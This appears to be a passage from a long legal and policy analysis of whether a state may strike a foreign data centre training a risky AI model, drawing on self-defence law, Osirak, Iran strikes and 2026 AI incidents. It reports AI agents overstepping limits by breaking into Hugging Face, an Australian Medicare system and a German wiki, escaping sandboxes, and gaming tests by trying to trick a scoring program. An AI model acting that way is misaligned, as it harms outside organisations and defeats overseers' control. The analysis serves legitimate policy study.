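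American policy researchers have begun to discuss strikes openly. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on competition between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks. The report recommends a scenario exercise about a possible American intervention against a Chinese AGI project, covering its timing and methods. A government could run the exercise and conclude that it should never attack. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents the report as a call for bombing, though the passages it quotes describe missiles and bombs as the final and "most dangerous" option.

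### Whether training can be an armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American specialists in the law of war, list three exceptions in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*: consent, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. State A has not consented and the Council has not authorised force, so only self-defence remains.

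In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force and held that arming rebels in another country did not qualify. A company adjusting the weights of an unreleased model has not used any force against State B.

Corn and Jensen considered whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development. They concluded that this development was "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack, which rules out a response in self-defence. They were writing about competition for military and economic advantage, not about a system that escapes human control. Such an escape may be more dangerous, but it is even less like an armed attack, since nobody in State A has decided to harm anyone.

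The Court has also refused to widen self-defence to cover dangers in general. In 2005 it ruled that Uganda had unlawfully invaded the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and said that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect its "perceived security interests" beyond the article's strict limits. It directed states with such concerns to the Security Council.

Supporters of force can cite the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Human extinction would threaten State B's survival. But the Court was considering which weapons a state may use once it has a right to defend itself, and State B has yet to show that it has that right.

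### The *Caroline* and the last chance to act

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, this means State B must wait for the attack. Many governments, including most of the roughly 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, resist looser readings. Others, including the United States and Britain, think a state may strike first if an attack is imminent.

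The traditional test of imminence comes from a dispute over a British raid in December 1837. The *Caroline*, a private steamer, was carrying supplies from the American side of the Niagara River to rebels against British rule in Canada. British forces crossed the river, set the ship on fire and sent it towards the falls, killing at least one American. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote to Britain that it had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the test and claimed to have met it.

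A ninety-day training run leaves time for deliberation. State B could hold talks, go to the Security Council or press State A to cut off the data centre's electricity. A strike would therefore be very hard to justify under Webster's test.

Defenders of early action reply that an attack should count as imminent when a state has its last chance to stop it, however far off the attack is. The *Caroline* test made sense when people could watch an army gather at the border, but a state that discovers a nuclear missile in flight has already lost its chance to prevent the explosion. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed judging imminence by factors including the probability and scale of the attack and whether the state would have another chance to act with less harm. The British and Australian governments endorsed his approach in 2017.

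The last-resort view is MIRI's best legal argument. Scher and colleagues say that governments need to halt AI development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would also have to control every use of it. State B could claim that its last chance to act comes before the training run ends, because the company could copy the finished model to other countries in a few hours.

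However, Bethlehem's factors help to decide when a state may respond to an expected armed attack, and they apply only if somebody is planning one. State B would have to treat a possible accident as an attack, and no government that has endorsed the broader test has said that it covers accidents.

In 2004 a panel of senior officials and diplomats appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted self-defence against imminent attacks but rejected it for more distant threats. The panel said a state with good evidence of such a threat should take the matter to the Security Council, because a law that allowed one state to act alone in this way would have to allow every state to do so.

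### The bombing of Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly finished French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel believed that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. Israel also argued that it had to act before the reactor was running, because bombing it after that could spread radioactive material over the city. This was in effect a last-chance argument, and State B would make much the same one for attacking before a model finishes training.

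In Resolution 487, the Security Council unanimously and strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It also recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The British ambassador said there had been no armed attack by Iraq and no instant or overwhelming necessity, which is practically the wording of the *Caroline* test.

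Resolution 487 is strong evidence against the sixth view, but it does not settle every case. It notes that Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspections. A host that turned inspectors away would get less sympathy. The United States voted for the resolution, but its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, explained that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which leaves some room for force once those means have failed. The Council also imposed no sanctions on Israel.

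Governments reacted far less when Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Israel did not publicly admit to the attack until 2018, and Syria denied that the building was a reactor, so other governments had no legal claim to accept or reject. Even so, defenders of preventive strikes sometimes treat the silence as acceptance.

### The strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, with Iran's nuclear programme as a main target. On 22 June, American B-2 bombers and cruise missiles significantly damaged three nuclear sites, at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan (The Washington Times, 2026).

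Israel's two main justifications were that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran, which had fired missiles at it twice in 2024 and supported armed groups that attacked it, and that this was the last chance to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence, meaning in defence of Israel.

Many international lawyers were unconvinced. Marko Milanovic, a professor at the University of Reading, argued that even on a broad reading of imminence, Israel would have to show that Iran had decided to attack it with a nuclear weapon, and that the public evidence did not show this. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, shared the aim of keeping Iran from a nuclear weapon but said the American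 strikes were not legal.

Other allies were more supportive, and the G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. According to an American military study described by The Washington Times, China's response was fairly muted given its ties with Iran. But China had publicly condemned the American strikes as a violation of the UN Charter, so its later caution isn't evidence that it thought them lawful.

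In early 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign against Iran. If June 2025 was the last chance to stop Iran, it is difficult to see how there could be another within a year. Defenders could answer that Iran was rebuilding, but if every recovery creates a new last chance, the test no longer restrains anyone. It is also harder to argue that the second campaign was limited to removing one danger. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) describes reports that AI-assisted systems helped American forces find and prioritise about 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

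State B's case against State A is much weaker than Israel's case against Iran. Iran had attacked Israel directly and was enriching uranium to near weapons grade. State A has not attacked anyone, and experts disagree about whether its company's model is dangerous.

### Private companies and accidents

Some governments claim a right to use force against an armed group in another country if that country is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. The United States used this argument in 2014 to justify bombing the Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Brazil and Mexico, among others, have objected that this stretches Article 51. The International Court of Justice has left open whether a state may respond with force to large attacks by irregular forces.

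State B cannot rely on the doctrine just because a private company controls the cluster and State A's government might refuse to stop the company. The doctrine only addresses *where* a state may defend itself. Self-defence still requires an actual or imminent armed attack, and the company has not launched one.

The position would change if an AI system escaped the cluster and began causing deaths in State B, for example by shutting down hospitals and power stations. Many governments accept that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its effects are comparable to those of bombs. It is less clear whether an accident can be one. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the International Court of Justice doubted American claims partly because the United States had not shown that Iran aimed particular attacks at American ships. If State A knew about the damage and deliberately left the system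 running, State B could at least argue that the damage was no longer accidental.

Apart from self-defence, international law sometimes excuses an act that was the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and leaked oil towards the coast. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, although it was a Liberian ship outside British waters, and no state protested. This is the closest thing to a precedent for bombing a dangerous object that nobody is using as a weapon, but the wreck was at sea and its owners had already given it up. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, this excuse does not cover breaches of peremptory norms such as the ban on aggression. An air strike on a working data centre in State A would be much closer to aggression than burning an abandoned ship was.

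### Why a treaty cannot remove State A's protection

MIRI's treaties would to some extent make Protective Actions legal among their members. Force used with a state's consent does not breach Article 2(4), and a government might consent in advance. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, allows the Union to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about how far such consent can go, especially if the government objects at the time of the intervention.

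None of this works against State A, which has not consented. Article 2(4) protects every state, and treaty members cannot authorize one another to violate an outsider's rights. Article XII also allows action against a non-party for activities that violate the treaty, which is odd because a state cannot violate a treaty it never joined.

The members also promised in the Charter not to attack State A, and under Article 103 that promise prevails over any later treaty between them. If Article XII authorised aggression, it might be void because it would conflict with a peremptory norm.

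The members could agree, as Article XII provides, not to treat a strike as an act of aggression. That would stop them from complaining to one another, but it would not bind State A or its allies. They could treat the bombing as an armed attack and use force in self-defence against the state that carried it out. For the same reason, a former member that had withdrawn properly would have the Charter's full protection, although Article XV of the annotated draft says it would remain subject to Protective Actions.

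The treaty's members would need a Security Council resolution to authorise force against a non-party. Article XII requires them to appeal to the Council first where time allows, but lets them proceed if the Council refuses.

### Error, pretext and escalation

If governments changed the law to allow strikes on the last-chance theory, they would have to rely on the attacker's judgment of what is happening inside someone else's computers.

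In August 1998, American missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. The United States told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defence after the bombings of two of its embassies in East Africa, and claimed that the plant was linked to chemical weapons. Its main physical evidence was a soil sample, which outside experts doubted. The factory turned out to have made a large share of Sudan's medicines. A data centre would be even easier to misjudge, since satellites cannot show what its chips are training. Article II's presumption would make such mistakes more likely, because the attacker would not have to find out what the model could do.

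A government could also use AI safety as a pretext for ruining a competitor. MIRI's drafts partly address this by putting the attacker under the same training cap, so that it could not bomb a rival's data centre and then lawfully finish its own training run. The broader last-chance theory has no such rule, so a country with the world's largest models could invoke the theory to stop everyone else from catching up.

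Every country could also invoke the theory. TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres, and points out that American companies' models are the ones that have escaped testing and attacked outsiders. If evidence of lost control were enough to justify force, the incidents of 2026 would have given other states a better case against the United States than State B has against State A. Very few supporters of a right to strike would accept that result.

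The most practical objection is the risk of escalation. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, warned in *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, its reply to the CNAS report, that such attacks would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is right, and CNAS also treats strikes as the option with the greatest risk of escalation. Attacks on American or Chinese data centres, which hold most of the world's AI compute, could start a nuclear war, one of the few disasters comparable to the one the attacks are supposed to prevent.

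Defenders can reply that a small chance of war is better than a large chance of extinction, and that a credible threat might make an attack unnecessary. Scher and colleagues think force has to be available so that governments will comply even if they do not believe in the danger. Whether the risk of war is worth taking depends on how likely extinction is, and the governments that would need a shared estimate do not have one. Bombing can also make the target more determined. After Osirak was bombed, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme, although historians disagree about what it would have done otherwise.

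### Data centres in an existing war

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026). The Intercept (2026) calls this the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. Brookings reports that Amazon confirmed structural damage, power failures and water damage from the fire suppression systems.

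These attacks are a poor precedent for bombing State A. Iran was responding to an American and Israeli bombardment that had begun days earlier, and it was not trying to stop a training run. Iranian state media said Iran had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

Once a war has begun, a separate body of law governs what each side may attack, whichever side started it. A civilian building becomes a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Buzatu thinks a commercial data centre that supports military AI can sometimes meet this test. The attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians, which could be serious if hospitals and banks used the same servers.

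The facts in the Gulf are still unclear. TechRadar says the attacks knocked out American military systems, but Just Security found no public reports on whether the United States had been using the Gulf data centres, and noted that its cloud contractors must normally keep government data inside the United States. Iran would also need a justification for using force on Emirati and Bahraini territory, which its war with the United States does not automatically provide.

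The danger a model might pose to humanity is not part of the legal test for military targets. If State A and State B were already at war, a cluster training a safe model for State A's army could be a lawful target, while a cluster training a dangerous commercial model might not be.

The attacks show how exposed these buildings are. Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes plans for an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and expects such campuses to become national strategic assets that need defending. A government that fears an attack may put its next cluster underground or next to an air base, which would make it harder to inspect peacefully as well as harder to attack.

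### A strike on State A's data centre

On the facts so far, State B may not bomb State A's data centre. Different facts could change the answer.

| What happens | Is there an armed attack? | May State B strike? |
|---|---|---|
| The run continues and the model stays in the building | No | No |
| State A's leaders decide to use the model for a devastating cyberattack next week | Imminent, if State B can prove the decision | Yes, if nothing milder would work, though not on a literal reading of Article 51 |
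| The system escapes by accident and damages State B, and State A promptly contains it | Doubtful | No, because the danger has passed |
| The same, but the damage is killing people and State A refuses to act | Disputed | Perhaps, for states that accept "unwilling or unable" |
| The Security Council authorises force | It does not matter | Yes, within the terms of the resolution |

Under MIRI's drafts, State A would become a possible target much earlier. The run passes the cap after seven hours, and members could then presume, under the annotated draft, that the company is trying to build superintelligence. They might begin with sanctions, but a member could soon say that time was running out and launch a strike. Under the Charter, State A could shoot down the aircraft and claim compensation for any damage.

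Even in the fourth case, State B would have to show that a strike was necessary and proportionate. Cutting the data centre's power line might be enough, and would probably kill fewer people than bombing the building. State B would also need to know where the model was. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so if the company had sent one to another site on day 80, destroying the cluster on day 85 would not remove the danger.

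## Whether training affects other countries before release

State A can answer many of its critics by pointing out that the company has not released the model. If an unreleased model cannot hurt anyone abroad, State A has few obligations under the no-harm rule until the company releases it. Before 2026, there was little evidence about whether unreleased models could cause such harm. That year, OpenAI admitted that models it had never released had got into other people's computer systems, including a government website in Australia.

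An unreleased model could affect other countries through its data centre's electricity and water use and the resulting pollution, AI agents that reach foreign computers, theft of its weights, or a loss of human control. Pollution is the most certain of these effects and has the least to do with AI. Loss of control would be by far the worst, and experts disagree about it the most.

### Electricity and water

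Suppose each of State A's chips needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server. The cluster then draws 140 megawatts and uses about 302,000 megawatt-hours in 90 days. If gas plants supply all of it and emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the run emits about 121,000 tonnes, or roughly three millionths of the world's annual emissions from fossil fuels. Cooling that evaporates two litres of water per kilowatt-hour would use about 80 litres a second. A country downstream would probably notice that only if the shared river were small.

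These effects are physical, so they fit the International Law Commission's 2001 articles better than anything else about the run. But an aluminium smelter with the same power demand would raise the same issues, and State B would not drop its complaint if State A switched the data centre to solar power.

### Break-ins during training and testing

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text and cannot act on anything. In reinforcement learning, developers set the model tasks and adjust its weights to favour behaviour that scores well. In many of these tasks, the model now works as an agent that runs code and uses websites, so it could affect computers outside the data centre.

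In May and June 2026 OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not intend to release. Many of the agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents could still reach an internal server that supplied software packages. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note there for other agents. On 26 May an agent found a way to make the server send requests to the internet on its behalf.

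The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, while OpenAI was testing its models on hacking exercises with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these looked for answers elsewhere. They found exposed Hugging Face credentials online, ran code on dozens of the company's servers, and took some private data. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an outside investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and spent days trying to trick the scoring program.

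Hugging Face is an American company, so the most serious incident may have been largely domestic. But the agents took credentials from its machines in four regions, and some of those machines may have been abroad.

The Australian case clearly crossed a border. An OpenAI model was researching public spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of a government system, where it ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved its own files, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The system held statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the intrusion to 18 June and reports OpenAI's statement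 that the model saw no personal health records.

It is unclear whether the intrusions happened during training or testing. The Straits Times describes an evaluation, while OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry that they happened "during internal training and evaluation" (The Standard's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*). Either way, the model was unreleased. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public address. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach otherwise, and that at least five federal and state websites were affected.

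In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) explains that the agents were supposed only to read the site but found a web request that let them post. They used it to swap test answers and ways around their restrictions. Counts of their posts range from 15,000 to 18,000. The researchers thought the posts probably came from internal testing, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The agents overwhelmed the site and fought its moderator's attempts to remove their posts. The site was offline when SecurityWeek published *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026).

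Outside testers have had similar trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure someone into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI is part of the British government, so if its agents had damaged a system abroad, the victim's government could have held Britain directly responsible without showing that it had supervised a company badly.

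In another case, closer to an ordinary mistake, the security firm Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. One model then broke into a real website whose address happened to match the fictional target's (OpenAI (2026)).

### What the incidents show about routine training

These incidents show that a model can affect other countries before its release. Developers cannot avoid the problem simply by giving up hacking exercises, because the Medicare task was ordinary research. The agents that behaved unexpectedly on American government websites were also looking up information, according to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*.

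Training may also make models more likely to break into computer systems. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their systems during a training run that contributed to the Hugging Face model. Some of this behavior earned rewards, so the training reinforced it.

It is much harder to say how often this happens. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, but we can't calculate a rate from that figure without the total number of comparable runs. AISI reports that Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%). These rates come from one deliberately permissive test, and the runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts that others had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution.

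Most of the known cases involve one company. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*), although its models had broken into three other organisations during testing.

The evidence about training itself also depends heavily on OpenAI's own account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks. OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out, which excluded the training runs of May and June. OpenAI had little reason to invent an embarrassing story about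 those runs, but it could have missed something.

State A's best reply is that good safeguards can prevent most of this. OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same exercises. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But software barriers alone are not very reassuring. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, a research model found a gap in the network filtering of a restricted training environment (TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026)). Physically disconnecting the cluster would be safer, but it would rule out training that needs live websites.

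The harm abroad has been modest so far. A German website went offline, and Australia had to investigate its systems and lost control of some unpublished statistics. In *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem observes that the incidents have involved companies and governments, but not yet relations between states. The Australian prime minister did raise the Medicare case at the UN General Assembly, but he complained about OpenAI's agent. No government seems to have accused the United States, presumably the host state, of supervising the training badly.

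### Stolen weights

A thief could send a stolen model abroad before its developer released it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about four and a half hours. Developers save copies throughout training, so the thief could take one before the run finished.

In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began a limited release to approved researchers. People around the world could then run the model, and Meta had no way to recall it. The leak caused no known disaster, but a leak of a more capable model might do more damage, since anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

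Theft is a weaker basis than an escaped agent for a claim under the 2001 articles, because the thief's decisions come between the training and the harm. The risk of theft is still a good reason for State A to require strong security. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and OpenAI afterwards quarantined the weights of the model responsible.

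### Loss of control

People who fear human extinction from AI usually have in mind a system its developers cannot stop. It might copy itself to computers elsewhere, obtain money or equipment, and then act against people who tried to shut it down. If it could do this during training, a run in State A would endanger every country.

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agrees in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence) and thinks it might be the last warning. The attack makes some early steps in the feared sequence more believable, because agents found unknown security flaws, shared them and kept going for days without anyone telling them to work together.

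The later steps are still speculative. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they depended on OpenAI's chips, so OpenAI could stop the runs once it understood what was happening. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But TechSpot reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September incident. OpenAI then paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). A company that can still pause its models has not lost the kind of control that matters for extinction, but these incidents make it less safe to assume that it will always be able to pause them.

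### What a small chance of extinction is worth

Expert estimates of extinction risk vary widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Other respondents, who were asked only about this happening through failure to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the wording of the question seems to have had a large effect on the answers.

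In a forecasting tournament in 2022, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between their estimates. All these figures are for AI as a whole. If a 5% risk were spread evenly over a thousand large training runs, each would carry about 0.005%, but nobody knows whether it is.

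If State A's training run has a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected death toll is eight million. A 50% chance that an escaped agent shuts down hospitals in State B and kills 200 people gives an expected toll of 100. By this measure, the extinction risk is 80,000 times worse, and it would remain the larger concern until its probability fell below about one in 80 million.

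Critics object that nobody can tell a chance of one in 1,000 from a chance of one in 80 million in this case, so the result depends entirely on whose guess is used. Averaging the guesses does not solve this, because the highest guess can almost entirely determine the average. If one expert says 0.1% and another says practically zero, the average is 0.05%, or four million expected deaths. In a related philosophical puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward. However little you trust him, he can always name a reward large enough to make paying look worthwhile.

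Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can usually rely on a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, but they have neither for extinction caused by AI. Nuclear regulators also deal with very rare disasters, but engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Another objection is that tiny chances of benefit count too. If someone claimed that the model had a 0.1% chance of preventing a deadly pandemic, the calculation would favour letting the run continue.

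Defenders of these calculations reply that governments have to decide anyway, and that refusing to state a probability amounts to treating it as zero. This is a fair point, and it suggests looking for measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Suppose a government values a life at $1 million and each measure would completely remove the extinction risk. At a probability of one in a billion, the expected loss is eight lives, or $8 million, which justifies spending $5 million on better monitoring but not scrapping the run, which would cost about $430 million at $2 per chip per hour. At 0.1%, the expected loss is $8 trillion, which easily justifies either measure. So people who disagree enormously about the probability of extinction could still agree on monitoring, but they would not agree on a ban.

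### Whether FLOP measures the risk

Lawmakers favor compute thresholds because a developer can calculate the size of a run before it starts and larger runs have generally produced more capable models. But current thresholds give very different results for State A.

Daniel Stauffacher of ICT4Peace, a foundation in Geneva, proposes a threshold between 1e26 and 1e27 FLOP, combined with evidence that the model's abilities are well beyond the previous state of the art (*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, 2026).

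| Threshold in FLOP | Source | When State A's run reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | Scher and colleagues' proposed cap | After seven hours |
| 1e25 | EU presumption of systemic risk | Day 3 |
| 1e26 | Bottom of Stauffacher's range, and a US executive order of 2023, since rescinded | Day 30 |
| 1e27 | Top of Stauffacher's range | Never (it would take 292 days) |

Stauffacher admits that a fixed number becomes a weaker guide to capability as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 1e26 FLOP run three years later with about 4.4e24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold.

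The 2026 incidents also show that a training compute threshold misses factors that affect the risk of break-ins. The model that led the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. Different safeguards changed the likelihood of an attack by a factor of more than 100 without changing the training compute. The agents responsible also used an exceptional amount of compute to reason about each task, which a training threshold does not count. For break-ins, it would be more useful to ask whether the agents can reach the internet and whether anyone is watching them.

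A FLOP threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which companies must answer questions, because it is easy to apply and leaves out small developers. But crossing it is poor evidence that a particular run is dangerous. Adding a capability test, as Stauffacher does, makes the threshold more accurate, but then nobody knows for certain whether a run is covered until the model is at least partly trained.

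### Two proposals for what to govern internationally

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, start from the reasons states have to cooperate. They assess nine policy areas using four factors:

- **Cross-border externalities.** One country's activity affects people in another, as in the Medicare case.
- **Regulatory arbitrage.** If State A required costly safeguards, its company could move the next run to a country that did not.
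- **Uneven governance capacity.** Some governments lack the experts to examine a model and would need help.
- **Interoperability.** Common standards let one country use another's test results or incident reports.

They find strong benefits from international work on overseeing compute providers, evaluating models, monitoring incidents, managing risks and tracing the origin of AI-generated content. The benefits are lower or mixed for distributing chips, protecting data privacy, tracing the origin of data and reducing bias. Only one of the four factors requires harm to cross a border, so governments could have good reasons to cooperate even if State A's run were harmless. These are reasons for State A to agree, but they do not create a duty if it refuses.

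Stauffacher proposes a much narrower binding treaty, covering only loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm, and only for models above his threshold. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and incident reports, and decide everything else for themselves. He models the treaty on banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure could endanger the global system. He thinks most countries will reject even this narrow treaty unless it also gives them access to AI, for instance through shared computing centres and open models.

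The narrow scope would make a treaty easier to negotiate, but it does not fit the evidence from 2026 well. Binding rules would cover catastrophic loss of control, which remains uncertain, but might not cover a smaller intrusion like the Medicare case. Whether a foreign government heard about such an intrusion would then depend on voluntary reporting, and Australia waited weeks under that arrangement. OpenAI treated the German incident as model misbehaviour rather than a security breach, and noted that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*).

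Dennis and colleagues' approach seems better on this point because they rank incident monitoring among the strongest candidates for international rules. Stauffacher could accommodate this by moving incident reports into his binding core. Incident reporting is a small burden compared with limits on training, and OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

### What evidence would settle the question

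It is not known how often break-ins happen in normal training. To find out, developers would have to report every run in which agents had tools, including runs without incidents, and let outsiders check the logs. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of its own data, which could supply part of the answer. Comparing connected clusters with physically disconnected ones would also help. If the incidents occurred only in connected clusters, State A could remove most of this danger by keeping clusters disconnected, without limiting the size of the run.

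Whether an unreleased model could cause *serious* harm abroad depends on what it can do. Testers could build an isolated copy of a hospital network or a power company's systems and see whether a partly trained model can disable it. They could also test whether the model can copy its weights to another machine and keep running after its operators try to stop it. If the model repeatedly succeeded against realistic defences, State B's case would be much stronger, while repeated failure would help State A, provided the testers had made a real effort to draw out the model's abilities.

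Researchers can't measure the probability of extinction by experiment, but they can test the steps that would have to come first. They could ask forecasters to predict specific events, such as a model surviving a shutdown attempt, and give more weight to those who were right. Years of closely monitored training without such events would make high estimates of that probability harder to defend, as long as the monitors had reliably caught bad behaviour that researchers planted to test them.

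Part of State A's position depends on what kind of training takes place during the 90 days. If it is all pre-training on a disconnected cluster, the model cannot reach State B's computers during the run, however large the run is. If the last few weeks include reinforcement learning with internet access, the incidents of 2026 are directly relevant. State A's company knows which is true, but State B does not.

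## Who could judge, inspect and enforce without permission

State A can deny that its company's run is dangerous and refuse to let anyone check, and no international body inspects data centres. If State B then accuses it of breaking the no-harm rule, there may be no court that can hear the case, because international courts have authority only over states that have accepted it. State A may therefore have a legal duty that nobody can enforce.

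### Consent to a court

The International Court of Justice is the main court for disputes between states. A government can accept its jurisdiction in three ways.

- It can agree with its opponent to submit a particular dispute.
- It can join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about the treaty to the Court.
- It can file a general declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any state that has done the same. About 75 countries have one. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them.

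Lawyers hardly dispute the need for consent, which one of the leading writers quoted in Sparks (2022) calls "a truism". States have no central system of compulsory settlement for cyber disputes (Franchini, 2024, *Guarding the Gates and Shaping the Battlefield*). State B's own courts could hear a claim against the company, but state immunity generally prevents them from judging State A.

States can also attach exceptions to their declarations. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, filed claims against nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because only those three had made declarations. The Court dismissed all three in 2016, ruling that the Marshall Islands had not made its disagreement with them clear before suing. The next year Britain amended its declaration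 to exclude most disputes about nuclear weapons. A government with a large cluster could just as easily exclude disputes about AI.

State B could at least avoid the Marshall Islands' mistake by sending a formal note of its accusations before it sues. The Gambia sent Myanmar such a note about its treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and filed its case a month later, having received no reply. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022), the International Court of Justice inferred from this silence, and from what both governments had said at the UN, that they were in dispute.

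If the Court appears to have jurisdiction, it can order binding provisional measures to protect the parties' rights until judgment. Ukraine got an order against Russia in under three weeks in 2022. The Gambia got one against Myanmar after 73 days, and it included a duty to preserve evidence. A similar order to State A, covering the training logs and saved copies of the model, might help State B more than a judgment years later. But State B would have to show an urgent risk of irreparable harm, and the run lasts only 90 days.

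### The protection of absent states

If State A has not accepted the Court's jurisdiction, State B might sue another state that has, such as State C, which supplies spare parts for the cluster. State B could argue that State C is helping State A break the law, but the *Monetary Gold* rule would probably defeat this claim.

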